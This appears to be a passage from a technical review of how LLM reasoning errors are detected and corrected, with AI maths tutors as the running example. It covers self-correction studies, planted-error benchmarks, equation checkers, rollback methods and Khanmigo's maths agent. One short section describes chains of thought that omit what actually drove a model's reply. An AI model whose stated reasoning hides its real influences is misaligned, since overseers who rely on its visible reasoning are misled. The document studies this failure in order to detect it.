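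Real models fall between these extremes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was right 41.0% of the time with one attempt and 48.0% with a vote among eight attempts. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 61.4% of the problems. Voting therefore produced a wrong answer for about 13% of the problems even though a right one was available, and for nearly 39% all eight attempts were wrong. Using the 14-billion-parameter step scorer instead of a vote to choose the answer raised accuracy only to 51.0%.

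Li and colleagues tested how many errors are stable by turning each of the 3,197 located errors into a separate question about just that step and putting it four times to the model that had made the error. Only 15.55% were stable, meaning that the model answered wrongly at least two of the four times. Most of the rest were probably slips that a vote could remove. However, each question supplied all the facts needed for the step, which may have removed the cause of the original error. A model that misreads the box problem can still double 6 correctly when asked, and may misread the whole problem again on the next attempt.

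A vote on final answers also ignores the steps. This matters little on school problems, because Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in only 3.5% of solutions with a right answer, but the share was 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A program can instead take a vote on where the error is. *NCV* (2025) uses this as a baseline, with eight checking chains that each look for the first wrong step. Votes on a diagnosis are harder to count because it can be worded in many ways. Even different models can agree on the wrong diagnosis, as they did when they classified students' slips as conceptual gaps.

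Each extra attempt also adds to the cost and, unless the attempts run at the same time, makes the student wait longer. A tutor could use voting only when a mistake would do the most harm, such as just before it tells a student that an answer is wrong.

### The wording of the chain

The easiest error signal to obtain is the text the model has already written. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore et al., 2026), a conference paper on educational data mining, tested whether a model's stated reason for a decision reveals that the decision is wrong. The models classified classroom talk rather than tutoring students. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro read transcripts of mathematics lessons and labelled what the teacher was doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning, with a short reason for each label. This produced 30,300 labels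 with reasons for about 10,500 teacher utterances that trained educators had already labelled.

The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from the reason alone whether the label was right. It used up to 3,227 single words as features, weighting each by how often it appeared in the reason and how rare it was in the other reasons. The best version, a random forest, combined the votes of 100 decision trees. On transcripts it had not seen, it was right 81.1% of the time, with an F1 of 0.83. Always giving the more common verdict would have been right about 54% of the time, based on the model's precision and recall.

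This F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike the F1 in ProcessBench. A program that gave every label the more common verdict would score about 0.70 on this measure and zero on ProcessBench's.

Wrong reasons were five times as likely to contain hedging words such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". They were also usually longer. Right reasons had more causal words such as "because", though these were rare in both groups, at 0.18 per 100 words in right reasons and 0.12 in wrong ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of contrast words such as "but" and "however".

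One published example shows how crude such counts are. In explaining a wrong label, the model wrote that the teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The researchers took "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it describes the measurement. The same sentence contains "because", which should have counted in the explanation's favour.

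The signal may also weaken as models write better. The program did best on labels from o3 and GPT-5, with F1 scores above 0.85, and worst on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at 0.75. Many of the useful words were specific to one label. For example, "verbatim" was a good sign when a model explained why it had labeled something a restatement, but it would mean little in a chain of thought about the volume of a box.

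In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) looked at full chains of thought instead of short reasons. Their program labels each sentence by its role in the argument, such as claim, evidence, hedge or comment on the model's own progress. It then scores the chain, basing 70% of the score on the sentences' roles and 30% on how one sentence leads to the next. Evidence followed by a claim raises the score, while a comment on progress followed by a hedge lowers it. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74.

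That is a strong correlation between averages, but it doesn't show that the score can be used to identify a faulty chain. On AIME problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and DeepSeek R1's chains had almost identical average scores, 0.582 and 0.581, yet Claude solved 32% of the problems and DeepSeek 92%. Wording seems even less useful for locating an error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a method that used only the text of the steps, with no labelled examples, found the first wrong step in 17% to 22% of faulty chains, about as often as a guess based on position.

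Penalising hedges in a tutor's reasoning could do harm. In the sound chain for the box, the tutor reasons that the student *perhaps* thinks the height is the longer side, and that the steps don't show whether that is true. This hedging is appropriate because the evidence is thin. A developer who filtered out such chains would favour tutors that settle on one diagnosis too soon, which current models already tend to do.

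### When a clean chain precedes a wrong reply

Step scores, votes and word counts are all based on what the model wrote, which may not be what produced its reply. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning models' chains may leave out parts of the prompt that influenced them. The score it proposes partly tests for this by checking whether a change to a pivotal step carries through to the answer. In the tutor's chain for the box, one could change the length from 12 to 10. If the reply depends on that line, the tutor's answer for the volume should change from 288 to 240. If it stays at 288, the tutor did not use that line to get it.

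A chain with no visible error therefore doesn't guarantee a sound reply. Suppose the prompt mentions that the student with the box is in a remedial class, and this leads the tutor model to assume a misconception where there was only a slip. The chain might cite only the reversed equation. Each step would look reasonable, and the wording would be confident. Repeated attempts would probably agree, because the prompt contains the same remark every time.

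## Whether a model can correct its own reasoning

The easiest remedy to try for a faulty chain of thought is to have the same model review it. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works, partly because they have used "self-correction" to mean different things.

### What counts as self-correction

*Self-correction* means that a model finds and repairs its own error without outside information. Suppose the tutor model has misread the box problem and got 72. If a program asks it to review its work and the model fixes the error, that still counts as self-correction, as long as the program asks after every answer, right or wrong. A hint about which side is longer, a calculator's result, and the news that 72 is wrong are all outside information. Even a bare "check again" reveals that the answer is wrong if the program sends it only after wrong answers.

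Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The model therefore could not change an answer that was already right. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer, its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 test had only 200 problems, so the first drop amounts to eight of them. But without the correct answers, none of the four models ended above its first-attempt score on any of the reasoning tests.

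The review prompt can also reveal a requirement that the first prompt left unclear. In one earlier test, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt made it clear that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-3.5 covered 53% of the concepts at first and 61% after the review. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 82% at first and 75% after the review.

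### The sceptical argument

The case against self-correction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To repair an error, a model first has to detect it.
2. A model that could detect the error would mostly not have made it.
3. So a second look without new information mostly adds noise, which can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself wouldn't give the right answer the first time. They suggest that the first answer is already close to the model's best response, and that asking the model to review it may only lead the model away from that response. Some of their results look like noise. Llama 2 solved 62% of the school problems at first, but after one review this fell to 43.5% or 58%, depending on how they worded the request.

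In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested error detection and repair separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 53% of the chains.

The researchers then supplied the location of the error. A program cut the chain just before the wrong step, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let it continue. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the program cut the chain at a random place. PaLM 2 could therefore often repair an error once the error was located for it. The random cuts show that a model can also repair an error by luck, so the first premise is only about reliable repair.

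Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this early work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that correction succeeded when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for the purpose. Developers have since trained reasoning models on a large scale, so results from GPT-4 and PaLM 2 may no longer apply.

### When a second look pays

A model can be good at correcting its errors and still lose accuracy by looking again. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the reason as a formula:

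change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate

Here *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a tutor model solves 97% of school problems. Over 1,000 problems, a review that repairs 40% of the wrong answers corrects 12 of them. If it also spoils 2% of the right answers, it loses about 19. It breaks even if it spoils about 1.2% of the right answers.

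Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the 29 open models in Zhang's tests, did slightly worse after trying to correct its own answers. It first solved 1,220 of 1,319 school problems, then fixed 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. However, a 1,024-token limit cut off many of its reasoning chains, so the result may not hold for full-length reasoning.

Llama 3.1 8B seemed to improve greatly on the same problems, correcting 381 answers and making 44 correct ones wrong. But its first score was 17%, far below what this model usually achieves on them, so many of the answers it corrected may have been unfinished or badly formatted. Across all the models, a review lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on school problems and in 20 of 28 on yes-or-no questions about a text.

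Reviewing its own answer helps a model most when the answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic problem in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a formula comes out true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 79% to 93% after it reviewed its answers. None of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

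On Humanity's Last Exam, where answers are hard to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 9.3%, which is close to the noise that sceptics predicted. Stav and colleagues also didn't test whether the models would have improved as much by using the same computation for fresh attempts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 got 83.0% of school problems right when copies of it debated their answers, and 88.2% with a simple vote among the same number of responses.

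Still, the logic problem is a good answer to the second premise. A model can miss an error while solving and catch it while checking, because checking may be much easier. The box is a mild example, since once the chain gives the length as 3, the model only has to compare that with "twice the height" and a height of 6.

This advantage may shrink as models get stronger. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points on the logic problem because it solved 97% of the cases on the first attempt. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that strong models' errors are "deeper". If so, the second premise may become more accurate as models improve, since the remaining errors are the ones the model has trouble detecting.

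### The self-correction blind spot

A model sometimes doesn't react to an error in its own text that it could recognise elsewhere. Tsui (2025) measured this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. When the 3 was in the user's message, the model objected and gave 2, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

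The full benchmark has 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school problems with errors written into the solutions, and 448 harder problems with real errors from other models' work. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

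Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12% of cases without "Wait" and 87% with it, close to the 84% it reached in thinking mode. The model could evidently already correct most of these errors and needed only a prompt to do so.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in the ordinary data sets he examined contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", compared with 30 in one large set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about mathematics.

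Part of the cause is visible inside the models. Tsui compared the internal states of two small models when the same error appeared in the user's message and in the model's own reply. Shifting the state towards the "user" version made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

Whether a tutoring model notices that a line is wrong could therefore depend on who wrote it. The model is more likely to object to 2 × length = 6 when the line appears in the student's message. It may miss the same error in its own chain of thought, at least if it has not had reasoning training.

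The test has two limitations as a guide to real use. Tsui added "Wait" only to chains that contained an error, so the figures don't show how often the word might make a model abandon a right answer. Planted errors may also be easier for a model to recognise than its own. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

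### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied how such models handle failures that arise naturally. They compared "thinking" models with ordinary ones, mostly from the same families and all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to check 15,282 of the models' reasoning chains for failures such as invalid inferences and factual errors. The recovery rate is the share of flawed chains, those with at least one failure, that still ended in the right answer.

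| Test | Thinking models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| Visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| Knowledge questions with images (MMMU) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| Logic (LogiQA2) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered two to three times as often on three of the tests, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on the logic test. Nyandwi and colleagues think the logic questions are best answered by quickly recognizing an argument's form, so reasoning at length doesn't help.

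The definition of failure may also contribute. A shortcut counts as a failure even if it leads to the right answer, and ordinary models took shortcuts in 34% of their logic chains, compared with 20% for thinking models. Some of the ordinary models' "recoveries" may therefore be shortcuts that reached the right answer rather than corrected errors.

Chains of thought containing a failure were 39 percentage points more likely to end correctly if the model revised an earlier step or claim. Problem difficulty could explain this link, because errors in easy problems are easier to fix. To control for this, the researchers had Qwen3-4B solve each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared its attempts at the same problem. In thinking mode, attempts with a self-correction were right 27 points more often than attempts without one, compared with 8 points for the ordinary version. Merely expressing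 uncertainty made almost no difference in thinking mode.

### Thoughts planted in a model's chain

Recovering from some mistakes is not the same as a general ability to notice that reasoning has gone wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested the difference with five reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought:

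- rambling with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly different question, such as finding *p*(6) when the problem asks for *p*(8)
- reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer.

When asked to judge these thoughts, most of the models recognised the first three kinds well but were poor at recognising incorrect reasoning. The researchers then planted the thoughts at the start of the models' own chains and let the models continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original level. Large models almost always recognised an unrelated thought when asked about it, yet they often continued it when it was in their own chain.

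In 29 of the 30 failures that the researchers read, the 70-billion-parameter model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once. Each time, it checked a detail of the planted reasoning but did not check whether that reasoning addressed the right question. A tutor that has misread the box problem could similarly confirm that 6 × 4 × 3 is 72 without checking whether it had understood the problem.

Telling the models to look for mistakes barely changed their accuracy. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, especially after incorrect reasoning. Even so, when the planted thought was incorrect reasoning or a full chain about a slightly different question, the models reached at best about half of their normal accuracy.

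von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more favourable result. They took correct chains from nine reasoning models, interfered with them at one of five points, and had the same model continue eight times. Some edits added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most conditions, nearly all problems still came out right in at least five of the eight continuations. Small models and early edits gave the worst results.

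The two studies differ in how much sound reasoning the model had to fall back on. Yang and colleagues began the chain with a thought from another question or another model, sometimes a complete one with a final answer. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step in a chain the model had written itself, on a problem every model in the study could solve. Reasoning models can evidently repair an isolated bad step on a manageable problem, but a chain that is wrong from the beginning is harder to repair, as the thinking traps on difficult mathematics problems also showed.

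Expressing doubt seems to help models recover. Normally about 15% of the sentences in these chains express doubt, and the share rose sharply right after most edits. When another model reworded a chain without changing its meaning, the share fell to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including inserting false facts.

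### What is left of the sceptical argument

A model can't reliably repair an error without detecting it, and the newer results don't contradict this. But models have become better at detecting errors. When Von Recum and colleagues repeated Tyen and colleagues' test with newer models, o3 located the first error in 64% to 92% of chains, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. These were PaLM 2's errors, though, so the result doesn't show how well o3 detects its own.

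The second premise is now much weaker. A model can make an error that it is able to detect, either because checking is easier than solving or because its training did not lead it to recheck its work. But the premise remains plausible for errors that are still there after a long chain of thought. A reasoning model has usually had several chances to catch these, and the models Tsui tested recognised few of the errors they had actually made.

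A second look therefore adds noise only in some conditions. Reasoning models do correct themselves during the chain of thought, and this often helps. A separate review afterward is less likely to help, particularly when the model is already right most of the time and has no easy way to check its answer.

### What follows for a tutor

A tutor has to reply within seconds, and a separate review adds a substantial delay. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, each review takes two extra model calls, one to criticise the answer and one to produce a new one. Repairs within the chain add less delay. After a wrong step was planted, seven of the nine models tested by von Recum and colleagues wrote chains only 9% to 20% longer. For most tutors, a reasoning model with enough room to finish its chain is probably a better use of the time than an ordinary model followed by a review. Pressing the model to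 reason briefly and confidently could save time but prevent some of these repairs.

A tutor that holds the answer key doesn't have to rely on self-correction to get the answer right. Huang and colleagues objected to experiments that use the correct answers, because someone who already has them has little need for a model. That objection doesn't apply to a tutor, whose job is to teach the student. The program can compare the model's answer with the key and ask for another attempt only when they differ. In the invented example of 1,000 problems, this keeps the 12 repairs and avoids the 19 losses.

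When a student brings a problem without an answer key, the developer's wording of the check probably matters. "Are you sure?" gives the model nothing to test. An instruction to put the answer back into the problem and see whether the length is twice the height asks for the kind of checking that helped on the logic problem. It won't help if the model misreads the sentence the same way again.

An answer key helps less with the tutor's other jobs, because models in Srivatsa and colleagues' tests often missed a student's faulty step even when given a full solution. A model reconsidering a diagnosis has to correct itself in the strict sense. It has no simple way to test its answer, and if it tends to mistake slips for conceptual gaps, it will probably do so again on a second look. None of the experiments above tested this directly. The tutor can still get new information by asking the student.

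## Interrupting faulty reasoning with outside checks

An *outside check* tests a step with something other than the model that wrote it, such as a calculator, a proof checker, a second model or a person. A calculator doesn't share the model's blind spots, and a program can run it while the model is still writing, before later steps build on a mistake. Most research on interrupting a chain of thought concerns models that solve problems on their own. AI tutors already in use have simpler checks, which run before each reply.

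### Testing equations while the model writes

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a program that tests the equations in a chain of thought as they appear. It works in five steps:

1. *Extract.* After each new piece of text, the program looks for completed equations. It splits a run such as *a* = *b* = *c* into *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*.
2. *Filter.* It skips equations that it can't judge on their own. These include definitions, which have a single symbol on one side, and equations whose two sides contain different unknowns, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0. An equation of the second kind usually sets a condition to solve.
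3. *Test.* It calculates both sides with SymPy, a free algebra program. If the equation contains unknowns, it puts sample numbers in their place and compares the results.
4. *Interrupt.* If the two sides disagree, it stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty step. It then adds a short message, worded as the model's own thought, which states that the line above is wrong, gives the two conflicting values and ends "Let me redo that step."
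5. *Resume.* The model continues from there. The program interrupts at most three times per problem.

The message contains neither the right step nor the answer, so the model still has to fix the error. If the program can't evaluate an equation in time, it doesn't interrupt the model.

The checks add little overhead. Each takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the model keeps writing on its own hardware. The model usually writes only a few more tokens before the program stops it, so the average loss was between 1 and 16 tokens.

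Elimelech and colleagues tested the program on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems. Three open models each attempted every problem five times with the checks and five times without.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The accuracy gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points required only 6% to 7% more tokens, mostly for the reworked steps. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers that contained a flagged equation and didn't measurably change on the others.

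The gains also depended on how reliably a model could already solve a problem. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's improvement came from problems that it had solved in some but not all of four other attempts. A correction adds no knowledge, so it does little for problems that are beyond the model, and problems that the model always solves leave little room for improvement. The number of problems that Qwen3-30B got right all five times rose from 796 to 958, which matters for a tutor because it usually gets one attempt before the student reads the reply.

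### What an equation checker misses

Suppose a tutor model misreads the box problem and writes 2 × length = 6, then length = 3, then 6 × 4 × 3 = 72. The program skips the first equation because only one side contains an unknown, and the second because it looks like a definition. It tests only the third, gets 72 on both sides and passes it, so it misses the error that began in the first line.

If the model had read the problem correctly and written 6 × 4 × 12 = 248, the program would have found 288 on one side and 248 on the other, and interrupted. It would also have caught 4 × 12 = 46 before the model used the 46 to calculate a volume.

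Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their program can fail to detect misreadings, poor strategies, correct calculations from a false premise, and errors that the model states in words. Depending on the model, the program found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers. The rate for school word problems is probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because much of the difficulty lies in turning the words into an equation.

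The program can also interrupt sound reasoning, because it checks each equation in isolation and may reject one that is true only under the problem's assumptions. The published figures imply that it flagged at least 40% of the answers that Qwen3-30B got right without help. Some of these flags must have caught real errors that the model later corrected unaided. Overall, the interruptions corrected more answers than they made wrong.

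Tutoring adds a difficulty because a tutor model often copies a student's steps into its own chain of thought to judge them. If the student wrote 24 × 12 = 248, the program would flag the copy and insert a message telling the model that it had made a mistake. The model might then correct the line and lose track of what the student wrote. A version for tutors would need to distinguish the student's equations from the model's own.

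### Restarting from a located mistake

An equation checker leaves the faulty step in place and prompts the model to repair it. In a *rollback*, a program instead cuts the chain back to an earlier point and lets the model continue from there. This could help with a misreading, as long as there is a way to locate it in the chain.

Chen and colleagues showed that cutting a chain before a thinking trap works better than cutting it later, and they built a method on that finding. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,661 labelled chains to predict where the trap is in a new chain and how likely the chain is to recover from it. If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, the program doesn't intervene. If it is between 10% and 60%, the program cuts the chain just before the trap and restarts it. At 10% or less, it also makes the reasoning model's choice of words more random or adds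 an instruction to rethink the problem from the beginning.

On five sets of hard mathematics and science questions, average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 64.5% to 69.1% for one with 8 billion, and from 67.0% to 68.5% for one with 20 billion, but fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for one with 120 billion. Four of the five sets are competitions with few problems, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. But Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the pattern arises because a strong model's chains are often nearly right, so a restart throws away good work.

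Predicting whether the chain would recover mattered as much as locating the trap. On four of the sets, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged about 71.5% without intervention. Restarting at every detected trap lowered the average to 69.1%, while restarting only when the chain seemed unlikely to recover raised it to 73.9%.

Restarting a model just before its first wrong step is sometimes not enough to correct its reasoning. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model reached the right answer 0.07% of the time, whether it restarted just before the first wrong step or continued from it. When it was shown a human-written solution, wrote a replacement for the wrong step and continued from there, it succeeded 1.56% of the time. The rate was 0.17% when it wrote the replacement without seeing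 the solution.

The percentages are tiny because these problems were far beyond the model. Although the purpose was to produce training data, the comparison is still informative for tutoring because a tutor often has a worked solution. A program that can locate the error in a chain of thought could use that solution both to discard the bad step and to supply a better one.

### Signals from inside the model

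The methods so far depend on the text of the chain of thought. Two others monitor the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tracks the direction of Llama 3 8B's internal state at layer 16 of 32. If the direction nearly reverses from one token to the next and the model's prediction is also uncertain, the program discards the latest token, slightly adjusts the internal state, and has the model generate that token again. The researchers derived the adjustments from earlier problems by comparing the model's state during a wrong solution with its state while processing a correct one.

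On 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 44.0%. It rose only from 79.8% to 81.6% on school problems, where the program intervened much less often, and stayed at 8.3% on AIME. The method was also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers monitored and adjusted layer 14, which gave a better signal of errors, accuracy on the competition problems reached only 29.2%, possibly because they had calculated the adjustments for layer 16.

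Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, use a model's internal activity to decide whether to intervene. They trained a simple predictor on school problems to estimate, just before Llama 3.1 8B gives its answer, whether that answer will be wrong. Given one chain that ends wrongly and one that ends correctly, the predictor rates the wrong one as riskier up to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With information from only the first steps, the figure is about 63%, because the model's internal activity is similar for right and wrong chains until late in the reasoning.

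When the predictor flags a likely failure, the program inserts a few words that make the model continue reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the program did this on every problem and when it did so only on flagged problems.

| Inserted text | On every problem | Only when the predictor expects failure |
|---|---|---|
| The label for another step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
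| A request to check step by step | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| "Wait", with a promise to double-check | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm", with a promise to think more carefully | −36.00 | −0.61 |

Restricting the intervention to risky chains avoided nearly all the damage but produced little benefit. With the best of the four, the program intervened on 12.3% of the 1,319 problems. It corrected 26 of the 90 flagged chains that were wrong but made 14 correct chains wrong, for a net gain of 12 problems.

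Tsui's tests did not settle how often "Wait" makes a model change a right answer to a wrong one. Here the word usually followed a correct solution, and inserting it on every problem changed at least 30% of the answers from right to wrong.

A tutor would probably need its own predictor. The existing predictor's ranking accuracy fell from 87% to 60%, not far above chance, when the same model solved the same school problems without a prescribed format. A tutor's chain of thought is even less like the chains the predictor was trained on, because it mixes solving, checking and guessing at causes.

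The four methods differ most in what sets them off:

| Method | What triggers it | What the program does | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimelech and colleagues | An equation fails a numerical test | Cuts the text after the step and adds a correction | +1.4 to +5.6 points |
| Chen and colleagues | A trained model finds a trap with little chance of recovery | Cuts before the trap and restarts | −1.4 to +4.6 points |
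| Gupta and Kumar | Internal activity changes direction sharply | Replaces the latest token | 0 to +15.2 points |
| Sun and colleagues | A predictor expects a wrong answer | Inserts text that prolongs the reasoning | −0.7 to +0.9 points |

The studies used different models and problems, so the last column doesn't rank the methods.

### When correction pays

Every method in the table can repair a wrong chain or spoil a right one. Whether it helps overall depends on five quantities:

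- *e* is the share of chains that are wrong.
- *s* is the share of wrong chains that the check flags.
- *r* is the share of flagged wrong chains that the correction repairs.
- *f* is the share of right chains that the check flags by mistake.
- *d* is the share of those falsely flagged chains that the correction spoils.

A repair requires a chain that is wrong, flagged and repairable, so repairs make up *e* × *s* × *r* of all chains. Spoiled chains have to be right, flagged and vulnerable, which gives (1 − *e*) × *f* × *d*. The difference between the two is

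change in accuracy = *e s r* − (1 − *e*) *f d*

This is the previous section's self-correction formula, with the recovery rate split into *s* × *r* and the harm rate into *f* × *d* to separate the quality of the check from the quality of the repair.

Take some illustrative numbers, which don't come from any study. A check flags 60% of wrong chains and 20% of right ones. The correction repairs 30% of the wrong chains it is used on and spoils 10% of the right ones. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the change is

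0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.054 − 0.014 = +0.04

The model gains 4 percentage points. For a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the same check and correction give

0.05 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.009 − 0.019 = −0.01

This model loses 1 point. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

*e* / (1 − *e*) = *f d* / (*s r*)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.02 / 0.18, or one ninth, so correction helps only if the model is wrong more than 10% of the time.

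A developer who replaces a tutor's model with a better one should therefore test the correction again, because a correction that helped the old model may harm the new one. Such harm may explain the loss for the 120-billion-parameter model in the trap experiment.

The results from Sun and colleagues show how small the net benefit of a check can be. The program flagged about 162 chains, of which 90 were wrong and about 72 were right. It repaired 26 of the wrong chains (29%) and spoiled 14 of the right ones (19%). If the model had made half as many errors and these rates had stayed the same, the program would have repaired about 13 chains and spoiled at least 14.

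The formula can also be used to check whether published figures are consistent. On 200 problems, the detector that Gupta and Kumar used flagged 27% of the chains that ended wrongly and 22% of those that ended correctly, so it barely distinguished them. The model failed 71.2% of the competition problems without help. At that detection rate, the largest possible gain is 0.712 × 0.267, or 19 points, which would require repairing every flagged wrong chain without spoiling any right one. A gain of 15.2 points would need a repair rate of at least 80%, which seems very high for a method that rewrites one token at a time. Gupta and Kumar also report rollbacks on 62% of the test problems, far more than these detection rates would produce. The gain may be real, but these figures don't account for it.

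Lowering *f* × *d* helps most when a model is already accurate. An exact calculation can do this if the program applies it to the right thing. For example, a calculator that multiplies 6 × 4 × 12 will never reject a correct 288, so *f* is zero and there is no break-even point. But *s* is lower, because the calculator can't catch a misreading. Predictors based on internal activity might in principle catch any kind of error, but they raise more false alarms.

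### Calculation inside tutors

None of the experiments above involved tutoring. Developers of AI tutors have mostly used a simpler setup in which a program does the arithmetic before the model writes the reply.

*Code Soliloquies for Accurate Calculations in Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. After each student message, a tutor model first determined, out of the student's sight, whether its reply would need a calculation. If so, it described the calculation, wrote a short Python program to perform it, and received the result. It then compared the result with the student's answer, allowing for rounding. That allowance could have prevented false alarms such as the rejection of 0.3021 euros in the Munich exam.

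The researchers had GPT-4 play both student and tutor in 450 such conversations about physics, then trained Llama 2 70B on them. In 50 test cases, the trained model always judged correctly whether it needed Python, and 97% of its programs ran. But it checked the student's calculation correctly in only 88% of cases, mainly because it had trouble rearranging equations, an error Python doesn't catch because it calculates whatever formula the model writes.

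Khan Academy's Khanmigo developed similarly, on a much larger scale. Before its launch, a team member got the answer 9 + 5 = 15 from an early version of GPT-4. Khan Academy later gave Khanmigo a calculator, and students sometimes saw a notice that it was "doing math". Khan Academy's *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* explained that the calculator solved only part of the problem, because Khanmigo could calculate correctly and still misjudge the student's work.

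Khan Academy addressed the other part with hidden working, which DiCerbo, its chief learning officer, describes in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*. Before replying, the model had to write out all the ways the student might have reached the answer. For the student who got 72 for the box, this could include reversing the equation for the length and forgetting to multiply by the width. DiCerbo reported that the change significantly improved the quality of maths conversations but gave no figures. A manual review also found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had steps, hints and solutions written by people, so Khan Academy changed the system to fetch these before each reply.

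### Khanmigo's maths agent

Khan Academy has since developed the calculator into what it calls a maths agent, a separate language model that can run Python and SymPy. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works during practice exercises. When a student sends a message, the system first screens it for unsuitable content. The maths agent then checks the mathematics in the message, and the system adds the agent's findings to the tutor model's instructions before the tutor model writes a reply.

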